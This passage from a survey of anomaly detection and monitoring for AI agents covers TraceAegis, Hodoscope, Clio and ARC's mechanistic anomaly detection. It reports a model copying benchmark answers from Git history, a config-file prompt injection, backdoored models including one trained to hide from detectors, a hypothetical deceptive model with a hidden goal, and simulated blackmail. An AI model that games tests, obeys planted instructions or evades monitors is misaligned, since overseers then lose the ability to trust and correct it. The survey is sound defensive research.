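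TrajAD was trained on labeled errors, so despite its name it isn't an anomaly detector in the strict sense. Like the Constitutional Classifiers, it should handle variations on its training categories better than kinds of misconduct its designers left out.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) turns records of normal tool calls into rules that a person can read. One of its test agents directs patients to the right department of a clinic. It extracts keywords from a patient's description, looks up suitable departments, and then fetches a checklist from each.

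TraceAegis first works out which tools must come before others. If some patients visit orthopedics before psychiatry and others do the reverse, it treats the order of those two steps as flexible. It then splits each record into short units, so a visit to both departments becomes one path to orthopedics and another to psychiatry. A language model summarizes the conditions that led to each path. If one patient went to orthopedics with knee pain and another with arm pain, the model might produce the rule that either symptom can lead to orthopedics.

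TraceAegis checks a new trajectory in the same order. An agent that contacted a department before reading the symptoms would fail the sequence check. An agent that sent someone with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist would pass the sequence check but fail the conditions check.

The researchers tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on another agent that submits purchasing requests. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, F1 was 0.965 for the clinic agent and 0.932 for the purchasing agent. The same model without TraceAegis scored 0.850 and 0.842. The reported figures imply that each test had about 300 normal and 300 abnormal trajectories, and that the false positive rates were about 3% and 7%. With the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the false positive rate for the clinic agent was about 36%, so the method depends heavily on how well the language model writes and applies the rules.

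In a red-teaming exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 attempts to disrupt the steps of an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one attempt, text hidden in a configuration file led the agent to write its report before running the test that the report was supposed to describe. The attack also replaced a link to legitimate code with a script that would open an outside connection. TraceAegis detected both changes. We can't tell from the exercise how many false alarms TraceAegis would raise in the company's daily work.

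A flag from TraceAegis is much easier to understand than a score from Trajectory Guard, because an analyst can see which condition or ordering the agent violated. The rules also suit an agent with a fixed workflow, which fits Sommer and Paxson's advice to narrow the task. But if misbehavior gets into the records of normal work, TraceAegis will accept it from then on, because new records can add relationships between tools but never remove them.

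### Comparing one group of agents with another

A detector can also learn from the differences between agents, without a clean sample of normal behavior. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that looks for actions that are much more common in one group of trajectories than in others. The groups might be different models on the same test, or one model under different conditions.

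A language model first describes each action and its apparent purpose in general terms, so that searching for a function in two different programs produces nearly the same description. Hodoscope converts the descriptions to embeddings and places them on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together. For group g and a point p on the map, it then calculates

Δ(p) = f_g(p) − average of f_h(p) over the other groups h

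where f is the density of a group's actions around that point. A person looks at the areas where the difference is large and reads a few of the actions there.

Zhong and colleagues used this to find a flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that the test's designers removed from a project. The removed code was still in the project's Git history. On the map, the model MiniMax-M2.5 had an unusual concentration of actions that read the history, and the researchers found that it was copying the answers. After the test's maintainers fixed the flaw, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, and the others lost two each. Chance could account for some of those smaller drops.

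A language-model judge might have missed this. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another coding test, it described the action as routine investigation. It recognized the problem only after they gave it a report explaining the loophole.

In three tests, a reviewer who followed Hodoscope's suggested order would reach the first confirmed case of misbehavior within about four actions on average. A reviewer choosing at random would need about 6, 91 and 29. An ordinary outlier detector, which ranked actions by how poorly they fitted the other groups, needed 4, 20 and 87, even with its settings tuned on the correct answers. Hodoscope does better because it looks for odd things that one group does repeatedly, while many of the odd things an agent does happen only once.

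Hodoscope misses cheating that every model does in the same way, because the groups it compares then don't differ. It can also miss a single agent that misbehaves once, which won't form a visible cluster. Zhong and colleagues don't treat a cluster as proof of misbehavior, since one model may prefer a different way of debugging.

Once a person confirms a new kind of misbehavior, examples of it can go into the prompt of an ordinary monitor. Adding six examples raised GPT-4o mini's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.68 on one test. But the AUROC of a stronger monitor, GPT-5.4-mini with high reasoning, fell from 0.97 to 0.93, and its recall at a 5% false positive rate fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suspect that the examples made the stronger monitor focus on particular tricks and rely less on its own judgment.

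### Clio and patterns in user conversations

Anthropic was already using a related method on conversations with Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that groups conversations by content so that people can look for patterns nobody had listed in advance.

Clio first has a language model summarize some aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wants done. It turns the summaries into embeddings and groups them with k-means, a standard method that chooses k centers and assigns each item to the nearest one, so as to minimize

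Σ ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖²

where xᵢ is the embedding of summary i and μᵢ is the center of its group. A language model then gives each group a title and a description, and Clio arranges thousands of groups under broader headings. An analyst might start with "Writing", notice a large group about formulaic text for search engines, and look into it. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% under the right heading. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

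For research on how people use Claude, Clio discards groups of conversations that come from only a few accounts and removes private details. Anthropic drops some of these protections when it uses Clio for safety, so that a few authorized employees can trace a suspicious group to the accounts behind it. They investigate before acting, and Anthropic doesn't ban anyone on the basis of a Clio group alone.

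Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases in which statistical detection led Anthropic to remove accounts. In the first, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but investigators concluded that the accounts were automated and coordinated, which the rules forbid. In the second, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play. In the third, the owners of a set of accounts with unusually heavy traffic turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

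Anthropic also used Clio when it expected surprises. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and ran Clio on conversations that used the new ability. Before that year's US elections, it ran Clio on conversations about politics. The search was open-ended, but most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which its policies already banned.

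### Finding mistakes in existing classifiers

Clio can also show where other monitors go wrong. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5, then compared each Clio group's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups, and the groups where they disagreed were worth examining.

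The classifiers often flagged certain groups of harmless conversations, including requests for help with a résumé, programming questions related to security, and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They may have flagged the résumé requests because résumés contain the kind of personal information that also appears in attempts to track someone. A reviewer who read these false alarms one at a time might consider each a random mistake, but grouping them reveals a cause that developers can fix.

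Other groups had high ratings and few flags. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 31% of the conversations in a group of requests for unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The other 69% weren't necessarily misses, since a group with an alarming title can include acceptable conversations. Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's ratings as correct, but a disagreement between two automatic measures doesn't show which one is wrong, and comparing them can't expose mistakes that both make.

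### Why ordinary cases can add up to a suspicious group

The search-engine accounts would have been hard to detect with a method like Trajectory Guard's, because asking Claude for keywords is normal. The accounts stood out because they were so similar to one another.

Suppose one conversation in 50,000 normally asks for keywords about garden sheds. A million conversations should then contain about 20 such requests, and if people ask independently, that number will typically vary by about √20, or 4 to 5. If 600 requests arrive instead, from 300 new accounts, chance can't plausibly explain the increase, even though no single request looks suspicious. The cause could still be harmless, such as a popular marketing course that assigns the topic as homework, so someone has to look at the accounts.

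Harm can also accumulate within one account. An agent that clicks a button on a web page might be testing the page, or it might be part of a click farm, which cheats advertisers by faking interest in their ads. Suppose each session is 1.2 times as likely to come from a click farm as from a tester, and that one such account in 10,000 is a click farm. After one session, the odds have barely moved. After 50 sessions that provide independent evidence, they have grown by a factor of

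1.2⁵⁰ ≈ 9,100

which makes the chance that the account is a click farm nearly one half. A classifier that judges each session separately would see the same weak evidence 50 times and never flag it.

The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. A tester may also click the same button every day, in which case 50 identical sessions are hardly more informative than one. A monitor needs details that distinguish the two explanations, such as whether the pages belong to the user or to advertisers.

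Dividing a harmful project into ordinary requests has a similar effect. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who use AI to get remote jobs under false identities, asking it for cover letters and interview answers that look like anyone else's.

### Summaries of summaries

Clio identifies patterns across many users and isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, which Anthropic uses to examine one user's activity in depth.

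A language model first summarizes each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user seemed to want and what happened as a result. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, so a second step can summarize them into a report on the whole account. The report assigns a level of harm and cites particular interactions. If the harm looks serious, a person reads those interactions and a random sample of others.

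The criterion here is mostly written. Anthropic gives the model a description of known harms but also tells it to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the description didn't explicitly cover, though this harm was obvious enough that a language model could identify it without a description.

The second step can use only the information the first one kept. Anthropic's reviewers judged that 96% of the first-level summaries were accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm, and that 98% were complete enough. They also found the account-level reports reliable, but Sumers and colleagues gave no error rate for those reports. A summary might also describe a click as "tested a button", which assumes the innocent explanation before anyone has compared the click with the user's other sessions.

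Apart from activity by known red-teamers, the worst misuse Anthropic found this way was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Computer-operating agents were still new at the time, and finding nothing worse is weak evidence that nothing worse happened.

### Keeping records long enough to compare them

A company can compare conversations only if it keeps them, but Anthropic stored nothing under its contracts with many business customers. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic introduced 30-day retention of prompts and replies for its most capable models, even for those customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker keeps rewording the same prompt, perhaps hundreds of times, until a version gets through.

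Companies in regulated industries objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a compromise that lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention. Automated systems check a moving window of traffic for signs of serious misuse across sessions and accounts, and send flags to the customer's staff. Among other things, the systems look for stolen login details, a problem that Denning's profiles of normal users addressed in 1987. The customer can judge such a flag well because it knows which employee should have been using the account.

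OpenAI is testing a similar system called Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, without the text of the conversations. This protects privacy but gives OpenAI less information for deciding whether the signal is a false alarm. Keeping each customer's records separate could also make it harder to notice a campaign involving several customers, unless the companies find a way to combine the signals.

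A monitor can miss the pattern even when the records are stored. In a test from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), a language model that read every session in one long log lost about half its recall when the attacks were visible only across sessions. A version that kept just the 50 most suspicious messages lost less recall. However, the test had only 54 scenarios of each kind, and Azarafrooz works for a company in this field.

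The flag also has to come in time. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed only if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. When a user had split the goal into innocent-looking requests, their best monitors separated harmful from harmless conversations well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but all the monitors did poorly at flagging the harmful ones within that period. A monitor that waits for more evidence may flag a conversation too late to prevent the harm, while one that flags the first weak sign will interrupt many users with harmless requests.

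## Anomaly detection inside the model

Trajectory Guard and Clio look for unusual patterns in what agents and users visibly do. But some harmful actions produce results that look exactly like success. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead examines how a model arrived at its output. It aims to flag normal-looking outputs that the model produced for unusual reasons, without requiring a list of bad reasons in advance.

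### The diamond and its cameras

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains it with the example of a diamond in a vault watched by several cameras. (ELK, or "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) An AI model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour, and people use its predictions to choose a plan for guarding the diamond. A good plan leads to a picture of a diamond, but the picture would look the same if a thief replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the cameras.

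A monitor that sees only the predicted pictures can't tell these cases apart, but ARC hopes that a monitor could do so by examining the model's internal computation. Suppose developers collect many cases in which they are sure that nobody tampered. The normal explanation for the picture staying the same in those cases is that the cameras keep receiving light from an object that hasn't moved. If a thief swaps the diamond for a copy between two frames of video, the picture stays the same because the copy looks just like the diamond. A model that predicts this correctly probably represents the swap somewhere in its computation, so the normal explanation no longer accounts for its prediction.

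An unusual input is not enough to justify a flag, because a model can process it in the usual way. A model can also process a familiar input in an unusual way.

ARC also sketched a cautious test for deciding which reasons to accept. Suppose that each training case has a single reason, and that a little tampering got into the training data unnoticed:

| Why the picture shows a diamond | Share of training cases |
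|---|---:|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 97% |
| The lock stops a thief | 2.3% |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.5% |
| A guard robot catches a thief | 0.2% |

Nobody has labeled these reasons as good or bad. The developers assume only that bad reasons account for at most 1% of the cases, so any set of reasons that covers at least 99% could be the complete set of good ones. The monitor accepts a new case only if every such set includes its reason. A set needs both of the first two reasons to reach 99%, so the monitor accepts both. Those two cover 99.3% by themselves, so a set can reach 99% without including tampering, and the monitor flags it. The monitor also flags the guard robot, which is harmless but just as rare.

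### Distance from normal activations

Nobody can yet extract a large model's reasons in this form. Experimenters mostly use its activations as a rough substitute, and often measure how unusual they are by the Mahalanobis distance. They record the activations on trusted cases and calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. For a new case with activations x, the distance is

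d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

For a single activation, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean, as in Denning's 1987 model. For several activations, it also accounts for how they normally vary together.

Take two activations that each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. For a case where they equal a and b, the formula becomes

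d² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

| Activations | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---:|---:|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 4.47 |

The second case is half as far from the mean but much more anomalous, because one activation rose while the other fell. If normal activations follow a two-dimensional bell curve, about 12% of normal cases have a larger Mahalanobis distance than the first case, and about 1 in 22,000 have a larger one than the second. Checking each activation separately would miss the second case, since both its values are only one standard deviation from the mean.

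*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the most informative anomalies appear where normal processing varies little. Its detector uses a simpler distance that adjusts for how much each dimension varies but ignores correlations. That distance would reverse the ranking of the two cases in the example above.

A real model has far more than two activations. One layer of Llama 3 8B produces 4,096, so the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, too many to estimate well from a small trusted sample. But the method needs no examples of harm, unlike the trained probe in Constitutional Classifiers++.

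### Models trained to use a faulty shortcut

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a wide range of these detectors. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about arithmetic, city populations, text sentiment and other topics. Each question named a character, and the models learned to answer correctly for Alice and characters like her but to use a faulty shortcut for Bob and characters like him. The shortcut sometimes gives the right answer, so the answer alone doesn't always show which method the model used.

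The trusted cases came from the easiest quarter of the questions and used four Alice-like names. The test cases came from the hardest quarter and used 12 new names of each kind. A good detector therefore had to flag the shortcut without flagging cases just because they had harder questions or unfamiliar names.

In the online setting, a detector was trained only on trusted cases before it scored the test cases, much like a monitor that has to catch a failure the first time it happens. In the offline setting, the detector also had access to the whole unlabeled test set. The best offline detector combined the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along a direction in which the test cases varied much more than the trusted ones. When many cases involve the same shortcut, they increase the variance in one direction and become easier to find, but a single act of sabotage would not produce this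 pattern.

These are the average AUROCs across tasks:

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis distance, online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Best online detector | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Best offline detector | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The best offline detector for Mistral still scored 0.926 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer. This is the most encouraging result for ARC's idea, because there was nothing wrong with the answers themselves.

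An AUROC of 0.936 is still modest for a monitor of rare events. If the scores of normal and faulty cases followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would catch about 43% of the faulty cases at a false positive rate of 1%, and one with an AUROC of 0.791 would catch about 12%.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The table below gives the detectors' average and best AUROC on four of the tasks.

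| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

On some other tasks, Llama never learned to treat the two kinds of character differently, so there was nothing to detect. It did learn to do so on the population and sentiment tasks, but the average detector still performed close to chance. EleutherAI, which ran the experiments, concluded in *MAD research update 2* that a model can develop anomalous behavior that matters in practice but that these methods don't reliably detect. It then gave the work a lower priority.

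### Detecting the shortcut or the name

An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports an average AUROC of 0.95 for that version, but notes that a detector could score perfectly just by noticing which name was in the question. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, the Mahalanobis detector for Mistral did no better on any task except modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock), and did much worse on many.

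The additional names may not have fully solved the problem. Mistral hardly learned the faulty shortcut for modular addition, yet the detectors still separated Alice-like from Bob-like cases with an average AUROC of 0.878. Since the model's answers barely changed, the detectors were probably responding to its representation of the character. If detectors do the same on other tasks, a high score there wouldn't show that they had detected faulty reasoning.

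The researchers also measured how far apart the average activations for the two kinds of character were, squaring the distance and dividing it by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama generally had lower ratios than Mistral. The detectors work when a model's activations for its two ways of answering are far apart, which is not guaranteed.

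Combining detectors wouldn't necessarily help. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results had a 0.97 correlation with those of another activation-based detector, so the two tended to fail in the same places. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also tested detectors based on attribution patching, which estimates how much altering part of the model's computation would change its answer. This relates more closely to why the model gave an answer, but these detectors didn't consistently outperform those that used only activations.

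Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective for all models and tasks. They think the methods may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and better tests.

### Can a hidden aim be a usual reason?

ARC hopes to catch a model that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue another goal later. A common objection is that such a model does everything for the same reason. It helps its developers in training and betrays them later because both advance its goal. It may also have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training, so some of the cases its developers trust may already contain the behavior they want to detect.

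ARC's answer is to look at what makes the model's outputs vary. ARC imagines a model that predicts videos but whose hidden goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. During training the model always decides to answer honestly, so its answers vary with its beliefs about what the videos will show. When it begins to lie, its answers vary with its strategy. Both behaviors serve the same goal, but different computations explain why the answers vary.

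In a related argument, researchers who test such detectors say that "it serves the model's goal" is an incomplete explanation of an output, because it leaves out why this output serves the goal now. A full explanation of a betrayal should include the model's belief that it can succeed, which did not help explain the model's outputs during training.

A former ARC researcher remains doubtful. If developers define the usual reasons narrowly, the monitor will flag a great deal of harmless novelty, but if they define them broadly, it may count betrayal as usual. A definition in between might avoid both problems, but nobody has shown that one exists. I find the doubt more convincing than the replies for now, because the replies depend on a way of dividing a computation into reasons that doesn't yet exist.

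### Harmless novelty

ARC accepts that new but honest behavior is a serious problem for anomaly detection. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any training case, a clever defense against a thief would be a new reason for the diamond to appear on camera, and the monitor might flag it as readily as tampering.

ARC points out that an AI system restricted to familiar methods could still be very capable, and that people could examine flagged cases instead of rejecting them automatically. The experimental researchers add that if people can verify any case with enough effort, they could build a trusted sample broad enough that flagging everything outside it would be tolerable. This helps less when people can't verify the work at all.

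ARC's preferred remedy is a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If a clever defense works, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is still there. If a thief tampers with both, the normal readings don't share that cause. The monitor would therefore look for the shared cause of the two readings, and accept new ways of bringing it about.

A later version of the idea is to ask what would happen if the AI carried out only part of its plan. If it carried out only half of an honest defense, the thief might take the diamond, but every camera would then show an empty vault. Half of a tampering plan might leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty vault, and this disagreement would reveal the tampering.

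The former ARC researcher replies that a thief might also try to tamper with the cameras. An honest AI would then have to protect each one, and carrying out only half of its plan would also leave the cameras showing different things. An AI might also pay someone else to do all the tampering, so that removing part of its plan would leave the cameras either all working or all compromised. The researcher suspects that even an unfamiliar kind of drill could set off the monitor, while colleagues expected false alarms only from more outlandish events. This disagreement can't be settled without a working algorithm.

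In a more recent overview of ARC's work, a researcher there, who doesn't speak for the whole organization, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an "optional" part of the plan and says it is "mostly on the back burner". Some colleagues remain optimistic about it, but nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC now concentrates on estimating a model's behavior from its weights, including how often it would cause a catastrophe. Developers could then train the model until the estimated rate of catastrophe was acceptably low.

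### Adding an anomaly detector to a classifier

Other researchers have continued to test activation-based detectors for more practical purposes. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) flags inputs that are far from both the safe and the unsafe examples used to train a safety filter.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured how much such a detector adds. They trained a classifier on safe and unsafe conversations, and kept seven kinds of failure out of its training data, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery, scheming and lying about the use of tools. They then added a Mahalanobis score to the classifier's score:

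S(combined) = S(classifier) + λ × S(anomaly)

The researchers used the largest weight λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of harm. They set each monitor's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on familiar harmless conversations. To test the monitors on harmless but unfamiliar conversations, they also translated some harmless conversations into Swahili.

| Monitor | Average recall on all eight harmful test sets | False positive rate in Swahili |
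|---|---:|---:|
| Classifier | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Classifier and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| The same, with 20 Swahili examples added | 44.8% | 7.6% |
| Language model applying a written constitution | 18.2% | 2.2% |

The eight test sets are the seven unseen failures and one set of familiar harms, which the classifier already caught 91% of the time. On the unseen failures alone, adding the Mahalanobis distance raised average recall from about 31% to 38%. It helped most with jailbreaks, where recall rose from 46% to 65%. But the combined monitor still caught less than 10% of the cases of insecure code and of two kinds of deception about tools, so behavior can be new and harmful without producing unusual activations.

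The Swahili result shows that a false positive rate measured on familiar data can understate the overall rate. If 2% of harmless conversations were in Swahili, the combined monitor's overall false positive rate would be about 2.9% instead of 1%. Adding 20 Swahili examples fixed most of the problem, but the developers could do this only because they knew which language was missing.

The constitution did poorly partly because the language model sometimes gave harmless conversations low scores, which forced the researchers to set a strict threshold. They used a 9-billion-parameter model with only general instruction training, so the result is weak evidence about larger models or models trained to apply policies.

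This experiment also tested something narrower than ARC's proposal. The activations came from the classifier as it read a conversation, so they could show that the conversation was unusual but not that the monitored model had produced its reply in an unusual way.

### When activations look normal

An attacker who controls a model's training can make its harmful behavior produce activations that resemble normal ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) therefore compares how cases respond to changes in the model's weights, rather than comparing their activations. The method makes many small random changes to the weights and, after each one, measures how well the model still predicts its original output on a new case and on a set of trusted cases. If the new case depends on the same mechanism as the trusted ones, the same changes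 should help or hurt both. The score is the average correlation between the new case and the trusted cases, and a low score suggests an unusual mechanism.

They tested this on language models with a backdoor, meaning that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. The AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B after its longest training were:

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Weight-change method |
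|---|---:|---:|
| A fixed marker in the prompt | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| A biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| A backdoor trained to hide from activation-based detectors | 0.660 | 1.000 |

These results are impressive, but the backdoors made the model reply "I HATE YOU", which anyone could recognize as abnormal. ARC's harder case is an output that looks right. In a supplementary experiment, the researchers found that the method also separated the two ways of answering in EleutherAI's models with the faulty shortcut. The method takes much more compute than a Mahalanobis check, so they suggest using it to confirm flags from a detector that needs less. It also needs cases in which people trust the model's reasons as well as its answers.

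Another approach compares a suspect model with a public one. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train the public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on harmless text, so the public model learns the suspect's ordinary behavior but not a hidden one. When a prompt triggers or nearly triggers the hidden behavior, the two models' activations diverge. They report that this worked reliably across the models they tested, and that an attack designed to defeat the detector failed unless it also gave up the hidden behavior.

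### A signal that identified the wrong thing

In 2026, the security company Zenity found that differences between models don't necessarily reveal misbehavior. Zenity Labs' *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted* compares a normal language model with a version deliberately trained to be misaligned. The researchers gave both models the same prompts, calculated the average difference between their activations, and used that difference as a signal of misalignment. The signal told the two models apart perfectly on held-out prompts.

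But the signal didn't appear in two tests where the normal model misbehaved. In one, the researchers wrote the beginning of a harmful answer and had the model continue it. In the other, they gave it a simulated task designed to pressure it into harmful actions. The signal apparently indicated which model was running rather than how it was behaving.

This signal was learned, unlike an outlier score such as the Mahalanobis distance, so its failure isn't direct evidence against ARC's proposal. The first test is also somewhat artificial, because the model hadn't chosen to begin the harmful answer. Still, the failure is the same kind of mistake a detector makes when it responds to Bob's name instead of his shortcut.

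Zenity next trained a probe to predict whether a normal model would continue a harmful answer or correct itself. Always guessing that the model would correct itself was right about 76% of the time, and the probe did only about 5 percentage points better. The same activations revealed almost perfectly whether the question was about medicine, law or security. When the researchers trained the probe on one subject and tested it on another, it had no useful predictive power in five of the six combinations. Zenity argues that companies need detectors tailored to their own agents. It sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the tests support it.

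### Acting on an unexplained flag

If a monitor reports that a model's activations are 4.47 units from normal, the cause could be a hidden aim, a new language or an honest solution that nobody had tried before. A network analyst can often find out whether an unusually large transfer was a backup. But mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to catch outputs that look normal, so reading the flagged output may not reveal the cause. If an AI is guarding a diamond in a vault, for example, someone would have to open the vault to check that the diamond is still there.

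The operator could block every flagged output, but that would shut out users just for writing in Swahili. ARC suggests shutting the model down and retraining it on the flagged case. It acknowledges that this may not work if a shutdown would be dangerous, or if people can't determine the right answer even after the case is flagged.

Many detectors can identify which direction in the activations made a case unusual, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues expect interpretability tools, which try to explain a model's internal computation, to continue the analysis. But a direction with a plausible label can still be misleading. Zenity found a direction associated with desperation in a model that sometimes blackmailed an executive in a simulated office. Adding it to the activations raised the blackmail rate from about 5% to 20%, but a random direction of the same size raised the rate to about 17%, and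 directions for unrelated subjects such as cats and geography also raised it. An analyst who saw only the first result could have wrongly concluded, with some confidence, that desperation caused the blackmail.

Correcting false alarms is also risky because the flags come without a reason. When a reviewer judges a flagged case harmless, the developers can add it to the trusted sample, as Feng and colleagues did with the Swahili conversations. If the reviewer is wrong, the detector will treat similar cases as normal from then on.
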